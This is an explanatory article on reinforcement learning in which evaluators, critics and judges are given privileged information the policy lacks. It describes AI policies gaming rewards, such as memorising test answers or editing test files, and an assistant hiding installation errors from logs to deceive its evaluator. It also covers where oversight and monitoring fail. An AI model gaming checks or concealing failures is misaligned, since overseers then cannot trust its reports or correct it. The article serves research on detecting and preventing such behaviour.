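# Giving overseers and reward models privileged information the policy cannot see

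## What the policy sees and what the evaluator sees

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score rarely captures everything the developer wants, so a model can learn to score well without doing the task. For instance, a coding model may write a program that recognises the tests, or a chatbot may pick up the tone that pleases its graders. One remedy is to give the evaluator information that the model lacks while it works, such as an answer key, a second set of tests, or knowledge of how things turned out.

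### The training loop

The *policy* is the model being trained. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the history to a probability distribution over the next action. For a language model, the history is the prompt plus the text the model has already written, and an action is one token (a word or piece of a word).

In each pass through the training loop, the policy responds to a prompt by sampling an output token by token, and the evaluator gives that output a numerical reward. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in outputs that scored better than expected and lowers it for the rest. The policy works from the prompt and its own text, but the evaluator can also be given information the policy doesn't have.

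Evaluators come in several kinds. A person can read the output and rate it, but people are slow, so developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an output. Annotators choose the better of two answers, and the network learns to assign scores whose difference predicts the choice. Under the usual formula, a gap of one point means a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer. A *verifier* is a program that accepts or rejects an output by comparing its final number with the known answer or by running its code against tests. A *judge* is a language model that is prompted with the question and some criteria and returns a verdict. Researchers often call an evaluator an *overseer* when it is a reasoning agent, human or AI, that the user trusts to score in the user's interest.

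*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *proxy rewards* for reward models, rule-based verifiers and judges. Each approximates a true reward that nobody can compute during training.

Many of the experiments on language models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of answers whose resulting score is positive and lowers it for those whose score is negative.

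*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sampled 16 answers to each question. If 4 of the 16 are right and a right answer earns 1, the average reward is 0.25, and each right answer gets a normalized score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model trained this way, went through 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million scored answers.

GRPO uses only differences in reward within a group of outputs. If an evaluator gives full marks to both a real solution and a fake that looks like one, GRPO reinforces both, and the policy drifts towards whichever it produces more often. The fake is an *accepted error*, an output that passes the evaluator but fails the intended task.

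### Reward hacking

Accepted errors become a training problem when the policy learns to produce them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J_proxy(π) for the proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_true(π) for the true reward. The proxy is *hackable*, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

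J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

This means that some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house of three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although the owner values the second result twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no cleaning plan that scores higher than another under the proxy is worth less to the owner.

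That case is safe only because the robot has just eight plans to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy may mix its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is always hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. The proof doesn't establish whether training would find a change that raises the proxy while lowering the true reward, or how much true reward would be lost. People who train language models also use "reward hacking" more loosely, for any case where the measured reward rises while the true objective stays flat or falls.

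Tests hidden from the policy can help an evaluator tell an honest program from one that memorizes answers. Suppose a policy must write a function and can see ten tests. Program A, an honest attempt, passes 8 of them and 16 of 20 other tests of the same task. Program B stores the ten expected answers in a table, so it passes all ten visible tests but only 3 of the other 20.

An evaluator that runs only the visible tests gives A 0.8 and B 1.0. Training therefore moves the policy towards B, and the success rate on the other tests drops from 80% to 15%, which is reward hacking by the definition above. If the evaluator runs all thirty tests, A scores 0.80 and B 0.43, and the same algorithm moves the same policy towards A. Real agents write programs like B. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a hash table of memorised test inputs.

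Program B exploits a gap in what the score measures, which Leike and colleagues call reward *gaming*. They use *tampering* for interference with the scoring process itself, such as rewriting the test file. More tests would catch the gaming, but the evaluator also needs a copy of the tests that the policy cannot reach to guard against tampering.

Developers had a cheaper defence before they thought of giving evaluators extra information, and many still use it. They keep a frozen copy of the policy, the *reference policy*, usually from before reinforcement learning began, and charge the trained policy for moving away from it. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities, and training maximises

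average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where β sets the strength of the charge. Implementations often estimate it token by token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, from the difference in log-probabilities. A token to which the reference gave a probability of 0.2 and the policy now gives 0.8 costs 1.39β.

The reason for the penalty is that a reward model has learned from outputs of the initial policy, so its scores are most reliable for similar outputs. But the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn, and Ackermann and colleagues note that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek-AI kept it at a low setting, β = 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could change substantially over a long run. For reasoning tasks, the company avoided neural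 reward models altogether because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

The penalty worked very badly against hacking in one test. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to return both its solution and the test file, unchanged. The reward came from running the returned solution against the returned tests, so the model could earn reward by editing the tests. The researchers measured this cheating with an original copy of the file. The hacking rate stayed above 96% at each of three penalty strengths (0, 0.001 and 0.01). They explain this result by saying that the penalty works on tokens while cheating is a property of the whole output, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the reference policy's phrasing.

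The test was hard for the penalty because a tenth of the demonstrations used to train the reference policy already contained cheating, so staying close to that policy did not rule cheating out. The penalty could also have been stronger (*DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04). But a penalty on distance from the reference policy discourages good and bad departures alike. The evaluator has to know something about the task to distinguish them.

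### Privileged information

*Privileged information* is information that the evaluator, or some other helper, has during training but the policy does not have when it acts. The term comes from Vapnik's theory of learning with privileged information, where the extra material helps the learner directly. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a classifier that learns to spot cancer in biopsy images. Each training image comes with a label and an oncologist's written report, but at test time the classifier gets only the image.

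Language model researchers have adopted the idea with little change. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, list hints, verified answers and reference rationales as typical privileged information. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, describe the version closest to ordinary schooling. Their policy has only the technical question it must answer, while the judge also has the source passage and a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria. They compare the judge to "an examiner with an answer key".

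Some privileged information, such as an answer key, is deliberately withheld from the policy, while other information does not exist yet when the policy is working. *SVM+*, Gavrilov's (2012) slides on Vapnik's method, gives a medical example of the second kind. A model must use a patient's present symptoms to predict the outcome of a treatment after a year. In training, it also gets a record of how the symptoms developed over the first three months, which no doctor could have supplied on the first day.

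A withheld answer can leak to the policy through a careless prompt or a misplaced file, so the trainer has to guard it. An outcome that hasn't happened yet can't leak, but a capable policy may forecast it or act to influence it, and the trainer has to wait for it or simulate it. Readings of the policy's own internal states don't fit well into either category, because the policy produces them as it works, and training that changes the policy can change them too.

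### Three places where it can enter

Privileged information can reach the training process through the score, through a critic or through a teacher.

| Where it enters | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The score | A judge grades an answer with the source passage in front of it | Which behaviour training rewards |
| The critic | A network that has the solved Sudoku grid predicts, after each move, how the attempt will end | In a sound critic, only how fast the policy learns |
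| The teacher | A copy of the model with the answer in its prompt shows how to continue | Which behaviour the policy imitates |

The thirty-test evaluator above belongs in the first row. It ranked the two programs differently, and so it changed what the policy would become.

A *critic* is a second network that predicts, partway through an output, how much reward the finished output will earn. The algorithm subtracts this prediction from the actual reward, so a token gets credit only when the result is better than predicted. GRPO has no critic and subtracts the group's average reward instead.

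What the critic knows has no effect on the average direction of the update, and the proof is short. Take any number b that does not depend on the token the policy is about to choose. Its average contribution to the update is

Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) · b = b · ∇Σ π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0,

where the sum runs over all possible tokens a, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The probabilities always add up to one, and the gradient of a constant is zero. What a better-informed prediction does is remove noise, so that the policy needs fewer samples to find the same direction.

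Under the condition set out in *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), the critic may see a fixed reference answer and other, independently sampled answers to the same prompt. It cannot see the later tokens of the answer under evaluation or the verifier's feedback on that answer, because these depend on the current token. The guarantee also requires the update to use the reward actually earned, unless the critic's forecasts are perfect.

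The word "sound" in the table matters because one common design is unsound. In that design, the critic has the true state of the environment but not the policy's history. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero, 2021) showed that this design lacks a valid foundation and proposed an unbiased replacement. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) later extended the unbiased result to any privileged signal that depends on the state.

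On average, giving the critic privileged information changes only how fast the policy learns, but a finite run can still produce a different policy. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), when the critic alone was given the reference answer, training reward rose faster, but accuracy on a separate mathematics competition peaked earlier. The paper interprets this as a greater risk of overfitting on its small dataset.

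Which row a network belongs in depends on how its output is used, not on its label. *SWEET-RL* (2025) describes a critic-like model that sees reference solutions, while the policy sees only the conversation. The model ranks candidate replies, and the policy then trains to prefer the higher-ranked ones. Because the model's extra information determines what the policy learns to prefer, the model counts here as part of the score.

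A *teacher* supplies behaviour to copy. In Lopez-Paz and colleagues' method, a teacher first learns from the privileged information, and a student then learns to match the teacher's predictions from the ordinary input. With language models, the teacher is often the same model with extra text in its prompt. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that matching the teacher adds an objective and so changes the optimum, which a sound critic never does. The teacher may favour reasoning that the student could not reach from its own input. But a teacher can use feedback on the finished answer, which a critic must not use.

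If the score rewards a hack such as storing test answers, an accurate critic with perfect information will only help the policy learn the hack sooner. A teacher can demonstrate honest work, but if the policy also trains on the flawed score, it will still be rewarded for storing answers. Correcting what training rewards requires better information in the score itself. It is not yet known whether giving the evaluator this advantage reduces reward hacking and deception, or whether the advantage lasts through millions of scored attempts, each of which reveals a little of what the evaluator knew.

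## Why a better-informed overseer should give better incentives

The hope that privileged information will improve training rests largely on an argument by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. His essay *Adequate oversight* (February 2016) considers an overseer that knows everything the policy knows and possibly more. This overseer only has to score each action as accurately as it can. The policy can't predict its exact score, but its best way to score well is to choose the action that its own evidence suggests is actually best.

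### The refinement argument

Suppose the policy has to choose an action a whose true value is U(a). Write P for the evidence the policy has when it chooses, and O for the evidence the overseer has when it scores. The overseer's evidence *refines* the policy's if anyone who knew O could work out P from it. The overseer scores the action at its expected value on this evidence, E[U(a) | O]. The policy doesn't know all of O, so it can only look for the action with the highest expected score given P, which is

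E[ E[U(a) | O] | P ] = E[U(a) | P].

By the law of total expectation, averaging a better-informed estimate over the possible values of the extra evidence gives the less-informed estimate. The expected score of each action therefore equals the policy's own best estimate of that action's true value, so the action with the highest expected score is also the one the policy estimates to be best.

The policy doesn't have to calculate any of this. Training includes many tasks that look alike to the policy, and reinforcement learning raises its average score, which approximates the left-hand side of the equation.

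Suppose a hidden fact holds with probability 0.3. Action A is worth 10 if the fact holds and −5 if it doesn't, while action B is always worth 1. An informed overseer learns the truth and scores A at 10 or −5, so the policy can expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5 from A. It chooses B, as the user would on the same evidence. But if the overseer can't check the fact and believes what the policy says about it, the policy can claim that the fact holds and get a score of 10 for A, even though A still loses the user 0.5 on average.

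The overseer needs to know what the policy knows, and knowing a great deal about other things doesn't make up for a gap. Suppose now that the policy learns whether the fact holds before it acts. The user's result then depends on the overseer:

| Overseer | What the policy learns to do | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Finds out whether the fact holds | A when it holds, B when it doesn't | 3.7 |
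| Knows only the 30% figure and ignores the policy's claims | Always B | 1 |
| Believes the policy's claims | Always A, with a claim that the fact holds | −0.5 |

Ignoring the policy's claims is safer than believing them, but it wastes the policy's information, which only the informed overseer can benefit from.

The derivation assumes that the policy and the overseer start with the same probabilities. Christiano noted that if they don't, the policy acts on a hybrid prior. The policy's probabilities determine which evidence it expects the overseer to find, and the overseer's determine how much that evidence counts.

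Suppose, for instance, that the overseer relies on an imperfect test for the hidden fact. The policy expects a positive result 40% of the time. It thinks the fact holds in 60% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones, so its overall probability for the fact is again 0.3. The overseer trusts the test more and thinks the fact holds in 90% of positive cases, but agrees about negative ones. It will score A at 8.5 after a positive result and −3.5 after a negative one. The policy therefore expects A to score 0.4 × 8.5 + 0.6 × (−3.5) = 1.3, and it prefers A to B even though its own estimate of A is still −0.5. Whether that is a mistake depends on who is right about the test. If the overseer could observe the fact itself, their disagreement about the test would no longer matter.

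### Thoughts the overseer never has

The argument depends on the policy's evidence being fixed before it chooses, but a policy that reasons first produces new information along the way. It may find a reason for an action that the overseer never thinks of, or a flaw in the overseer's scoring. P then contains information that O lacks, and the equation no longer holds.

A more intelligent overseer won't necessarily know everything the policy knows, because intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will have the same thoughts as the policy. For example, a policy asked to write an original story might copy one from a book. The policy knows which book it copied, but the overseer might have to search every book to find out, even if it reads and writes better than the policy.

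Searching for high scores also makes an overseer's rare errors common. If the overseer badly overrates one action in a thousand, a policy that picks actions at random will choose an overrated one about once in a thousand tries, but a policy that looks for the highest score will choose one every time it finds one.

Christiano called this the *informed oversight* problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates it with tasks in which producing an answer is much easier than checking one. In one, the policy has to write down part of a solution to a Sudoku puzzle, and the fragment is valuable if it belongs to some complete solution. The policy solves the whole puzzle and copies out a few cells. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but the puzzle has many solutions, and most of those the overseer finds don't match the fragment, so it can't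 tell whether the fragment is valuable.

A cleaner version uses a one-way function such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A string is valuable if the function produces it from some input that begins with 111. The policy picks such an input, runs the function and submits the result. The overseer can't tell this result from a random string, so it has no good way to reward valuable strings.

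Both of these cases are easy to fix, as a comment on the Arbital page points out. The policy can show the overseer the completed grid or the original input, which the overseer can check quickly, and it is simple to reward the policy for doing so. The reverse task is harder. Suppose a string is valuable only if it is *not* the output for any short input that begins with 111. A well-behaved policy generates a random string, but it has no short proof that the string meets this condition. If a badly behaved policy produces a string that fails the condition, it has a short proof of the failure but no reason to reveal it. The same difficulty arises with pictures that must not contain hidden messages. The comment adds that realistic tasks will have arguments on both sides, so the overseer needs some way to get the negative ones from the policy.

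One proposed reply is to show the overseer the policy's reasoning as well as its action. If the overseer can use everything the policy thought of, its evidence again includes all of the policy's, and the original argument holds. According to Arbital, this is difficult because the overseer then has to understand something about how the policy's mind is built. A neural network's reasoning is partly a long list of numbers, and an overseer can have the numbers without knowing what they mean. Lie detectors trained on a model's internal states are an attempt to interpret them.

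Christiano also raised the possibility of rewarding the policy for explanations, by adding a bonus for how informative its explanation was to the overseer's evaluation of its action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that a good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's opinion of the action, so the policy loses on the evaluation what it gains from the bonus. The overseer most needs the explanation in these cases. The Arbital comment raises a different concern, that a policy that chooses both the action and the explanation will favour actions that give it a lot to explain.

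In later work, Christiano called the property an overseer would need *universality*. Roughly, an overseer is universal with respect to a policy if we would trust its beliefs over any beliefs we could reasonably attribute to the policy. When a policy chooses one action over another because it scores higher, a universal overseer must think that action is better, and nobody has a better-informed opinion with which to dispute that judgment. This definition makes the refinement argument's requirement precise, but how to build such an overseer remains an open question. A less ambitious approach is to wait and see how the action turns out, which gives the overseer new evidence without requiring access to the policy's reasoning.

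### When the evaluator sees less than the policy

Many evaluators know less than the policy they evaluate, unlike Christiano's overseer. A person who rates a coding assistant may see only its final message and a log, while the assistant saw every file and every error. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what training does in this situation when it uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy against a reward model learned from people's comparisons.

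In their model, the policy sees the full state of a computer but the evaluator sees only a log. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the session with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything. If the same events always produce the same log, and there are enough comparisons, the reward model learns each session's *apparent* value, which is how good the session looks to someone who has only the log. Training then maximises policy π's average apparent value, J_obs(π), but the user wants to maximise its average true value, J_true(π).

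Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's mistakes into two quantities. The overestimation error E⁺ of a session is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which its true value exceeds its apparent value, or zero. Averaging over the sessions that a policy produces gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π). They then define two kinds of bad behaviour relative to a comparison policy π′:

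- π shows *deceptive inflation* if E⁺(π) > E⁺(π′) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π′). It looks better than π′, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- π shows *overjustification* if E⁻(π) < E⁻(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′). It does worse than π′, and the evaluator underestimates it less.

The main theorem concerns a policy that has the highest apparent value but not the highest true value. Compared with a policy that has the highest true value but not the highest apparent value, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

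The proof rests on one identity. For any session, E⁺ − E⁻ is just the apparent value minus the true value, so on average

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J_true(π).

The wrongly chosen policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the wrongly chosen policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation together with a higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true value is overjustification.

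Their main example shows both. An assistant has to install graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics cards. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off, so that a failure doesn't appear in the log, and the user counts a concealed failure as 1 point worse than an open one. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the assistant stopped after the drivers or that it hid a failure.

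Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator thinks a silent log is as likely as not to conceal a failure. Installing with normal logging is worth 3.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. Installing with error messages switched off is worth only 3 on average, but the evaluator values a silent log at −2 when the true value is −5, which raises the average apparent value to 4.5. Training therefore favors the assistant that hides its errors, which is deceptive inflation. Normal logging would score higher only if the evaluator were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

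A suspicious evaluator can also create bad incentives. Now suppose CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The best plan is to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, but the evaluator scores it at −4.4 because the log is silent. Trying CUDA with full logging is worth −2.5 and is scored correctly, so training favors it. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, which leaves the user 3.5 points worse off, to show the evaluator that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting accounting for last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. When they ran standard RLHF with a simulated evaluator in both settings, it chose the policies that these calculations predict.

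A log that recorded every error would solve both problems, because apparent and true value would then agree. Without such a log, the training algorithm can try to allow for what the evaluator couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four cases where standard RLHF went wrong, giving the algorithm an exact model of what the evaluator would believe after reading each log. It found the best policy in three cases, once by what they consider luck. In the fourth, the resulting policy still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the error messages were on, so no number of comparisons could reveal how much the user would value each version. Real evaluators would be harder to allow for, because nobody knows their beliefs so precisely.

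The one exception is the unrealistic case where the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the log and reasons perfectly. J_obs then equals J_true however little the log contains because, by the law of total expectation, the evaluator's errors cancel out over the policy's sessions. In the CUDA example, such an evaluator would know that this assistant always tries the installation, so silence must mean a hidden failure. Ordinary evaluators go wrong because they don't fully update their interpretation of silence as training changes the policy.

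### What the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when the evaluator is a verifier, a developer can't in general spot these problems by watching training, however closely. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They assume that the verifier never changes, accepts every correct response and also accepts some incorrect ones. The training record contains every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, but no other information about which responses are correct.

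The first result is about detecting whether the verifier accepts any wrong responses. It compares two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. If training starts from the same parameters with the same random draws, the policy gives the same first response in both worlds, the verifier returns the same verdict, and the algorithm makes the same update. The next response is then the same too, and by induction the two training records are identical. Any alarm computed from the record goes off in both worlds or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

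Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help a monitor identify which ones. Suppose some accepted responses are right and others are wrong in one world, and a second world has those labels swapped. The records are again identical. Whichever label the monitor gives a particular accepted response, it is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its chance of error on that response is 50% or more in at least one world.

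The same swap shows that no correction computed from the record alone is guaranteed to work. Suppose a correction makes accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely. In the swapped world the record is the same, so the training algorithm would make the same correction, which would make correct responses less likely without making accepted errors less likely.

This covers the KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and the reference policy. The penalty keeps the probability of accepted errors within √(KL/2) of its starting value, but it doesn't control whether that probability rises or falls. The limit can also be very loose. In the idealised training that Moya and colleagues analyse, a policy that starts at the reference with 70% of its responses accepted can reach a KL divergence of up to 0.3/β. With β = 0.04 that is 7.5, so the formula allows the probability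 to move by up to 1.9, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 1.

Moya and colleagues also simulated a simple one-step choice problem in which two-thirds of responses were accepted at the start. When 10% of the accepted responses were errors, training improved both the reward and the true success rate. At 30%, the success rate rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The reward rose in all three cases, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the declines.

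These theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling of the accepted responses, and many of those labellings are absurd. For a coding task, a table of memorised test answers might be the correct program in the swapped world, and a working algorithm the wrong one. Anyone who understands the task can dismiss that world, but the verifier's verdicts alone don't rule it out. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor with knowledge of the task may well succeed. They show that it needs this knowledge, and that more verdicts from the same verifier can't replace it.

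### Breaking the limit with audits

An audit supplies the missing information for one response at a time by revealing whether an accepted response is correct. The obvious way to use audits, lowering the probability of the errors they uncover, can also lower the probability of correct responses, because all of a policy's responses depend on the same parameters. Moya and colleagues designed a *projected audit correction* to avoid this problem.

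Let g be the gradient of the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and h the gradient of the probability of an accepted error. Ordinary training moves the parameters along g. The correction takes h, removes the part of it that lies along g, and subtracts what is left:

update = g − λh⊥, where h⊥ = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g,

and λ sets the strength of the correction. Because h⊥ is at right angles to g, the correction has no immediate effect on the total probability of acceptance. Accepted responses are either correct or errors, so whatever probability it takes from the errors must go to correct responses. Errors become less likely overall once λ‖h⊥‖² is greater than g·h, which is to say once the correction outweighs the push towards errors from the verifier's reward. The proof assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every accepted error the policy might produce.

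Auditing every accepted response would take a lot of work, but random audits can be used instead. If each accepted response is audited with probability ρ, counting each error found 1/ρ times gives an estimate of h that is correct on average. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* uses the same arithmetic for deterrence, proposing a penalty that grows as the chance of detection shrinks. When ρ is small, the estimate is noisy, so an individual update may still go in the wrong direction.

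The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model, which had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule. A correct answer had all twelve digits right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could satisfy the verifier by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. It then trained for 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses in each. The table gives averages over five runs on prompts not used in training.

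| Training method | Share of accepted responses audited | Accepted by the verifier | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

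GRPO alone produced a model that almost always passed the verifier but was almost never right, so verifier scores could not distinguish it from the models that had learned the task. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses, rather than all of them, reduced the projected correction's average number of audits per run from 293 to 72 and lowered accuracy by only two percentage points.

Most of the benefit came from the audits themselves. The simpler correction, without the projection, had about the same or slightly better final results in every comparison. The projection mainly sped up learning. After five rounds with full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct with the projection and 65.6% without it.

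The experiment was favourable to audits in some ways. The model had one obvious way to cheat, which the researchers had planted and it had already practised, and the audits never made a mistake. Audits of an agent's work on a large software project would be slower and less reliable. The choice of responses to audit also matters. In the language model experiment, the researchers audited a random sample of the policy's current responses, so any accepted response could be audited. In a simulation with a small neural network, they instead fixed the set of audited responses in advance. When that set covered only a small share of the errors, the policy still produced many errors at the end of training.

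## Judges that hold answer keys, source documents and rubrics

The simplest way to give a judge privileged information is to add it to the judge's prompt and leave it out of the policy's. A judge given the right answer only has to compare the policy's answer with it instead of solving the problem, so a fairly weak model can often grade answers to questions it would get wrong itself.

### From a rubric to a reward

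Bhattarai and colleagues, whose judge has the source passage and a rubric while the policy has only the question, give the arithmetic. In a rubric with M criteria, criterion j has a weight w_j, a description and a list of things the answer must contain. The judge returns a score s_j between 0 and w_j for each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / W, where W = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_M.

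If the judge's output doesn't follow the required format, the answer gets a reward of zero.

Suppose the source is a report on steel samples that corroded more slowly after a hundred hours in salt water, and the question asks why. A possible rubric, with the scores of two answers, is:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that an oxide layer formed on the steel | 4 | 4 | 2 |
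| Explains that the layer keeps oxygen out | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gives the change in corrosion rate (0.8 to 0.2 mm a year) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes that the tests covered only one temperature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the correct technical terms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Answer A earns 0.7 and answer B earns 0.4. The paper's version of GRPO compares each reward with the average of the other answers in the group. If the group contains A, B and two more answers that earned 0.4, A is 0.3 above the average of the others, and B is 0.1 below. Training therefore makes A more likely and the other three less likely. An evaluator that passed only complete answers would fail all four, and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

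The hidden material matters most for the third criterion. If the policy invents a plausible corrosion rate, a judge that has neither the passage nor the expected figure can't distinguish it from the real measurement.

Scoring the criteria separately can also reduce noise. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance of the total falls by a factor of W² / (w₁² + … + w_M²). This factor is 100/26, or about 3.8, for this rubric, and would be 5 if all five weights were equal. Errors that the criteria share, such as a bias towards confident prose, don't average out. A finer score also gives the policy more information about the hidden rubric than a pass or fail would.

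### A run on 100,000 documents

Bhattarai and colleagues built their training tasks from about 100,000 documents from the US Office of Scientific and Technical Information. A large model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the questions and the rubrics, which had five to ten criteria each. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged the answers. Each training step required 2,048 judgments (64 questions with 32 answers each), so the researchers used the stronger model only once, to write the rubrics.

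The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. On questions it hadn't trained on, it earned 26.1% of the available reward before GRPO and 71.7% after. A copy trained instead on question-and-answer pairs drawn from the same documents reached 41.8%.

The GRPO model also improved on tests unrelated to the documents. It gained about one point on GSM8K and three on MATH, both math tests, and eight to nine points on two versions of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The original model scored about 25% on GPQA, no better than guessing among four options, so some of that gain may reflect better handling of the test format.

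None of these comparisons isolates the effect of hiding the passage. The original model had no further training, and the 41.8% model learned by a different method from a different signal. Isolating the effect would have required two more GRPO runs, one in which the policy also had the passage and one in which the judge didn't have it. The second of these might have given much the same result, because the researchers required every rubric to make sense without its source.

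The 71.7% figure is also hard to interpret because the same judge was used for training and testing. A policy that learned to exploit this judge would score well on both. The researchers acknowledge this, but they had no human ratings or second judge to rule out exploitation. They also did only one run.

### How much a key improves grading

In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) measured how giving a judge reference solutions, rating guidelines or written descriptions of images affects its accuracy. They suggest that stored search results and earlier human ratings could also help.

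One test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Guidelines raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, from 88.1% to 94.4%. The gain was larger on a subset of difficult chat prompts, where accuracy rose from 80.6% to 89.7%. On the same subset, the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 63.5% to 77.2%.

For RewardBench's ordinary chat and safety prompts, the researchers gave 20 rated responses from each subset to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote general guidelines for the whole subset. For the difficult chat and reasoning prompts, they wrote a guideline by hand. These guidelines were not answer keys, so the result shows only that a judge improves when it is given a description of what the raters of a particular benchmark wanted.

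The better evidence for answer keys comes from two other tests. On Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, giving the judge extra material more than doubled the correlation between its ratings and the average human rating, and tripled it on the hard questions. The reference answer helped more than the guidelines or the image description. Individual human raters also improved, but by less.

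The other test used olympiad-level mathematics problems. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the worked solution raised the correlation between its ratings and those of human experts from 0.34 to 0.71. A program that checked only the final answer reached 0.60. Such a program rates two wrong attempts equally, while a judge with the full solution can prefer the one that got further.

Zhou and colleagues also estimated what share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors on Vibe-Eval a simple bias could explain. With the extra material, the share that fit a preference for longer responses fell from 73.3% to 63.6%, and the share that fit a preference for heavy formatting fell from 20.0% to 9.1%. The share that fit a preference for the model's own responses barely changed, from 43.3% to 45.5%. These percentages could come from as few as 30 errors without the material and 11 with it, so small differences mean little.

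A judge also needs instructions for using its key. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models as judges on five sets of human preferences, with reference answers written by GPT-4o. Average accuracy was 73.7% with the paper's own prompt and no reference. It rose to 79.1% when the prompt included the reference and told the judge to check facts against it and discourage extra material. Two older prompts that included a reference with little guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. Weak judges gained the most. Mistral-7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B stayed at about 86%.

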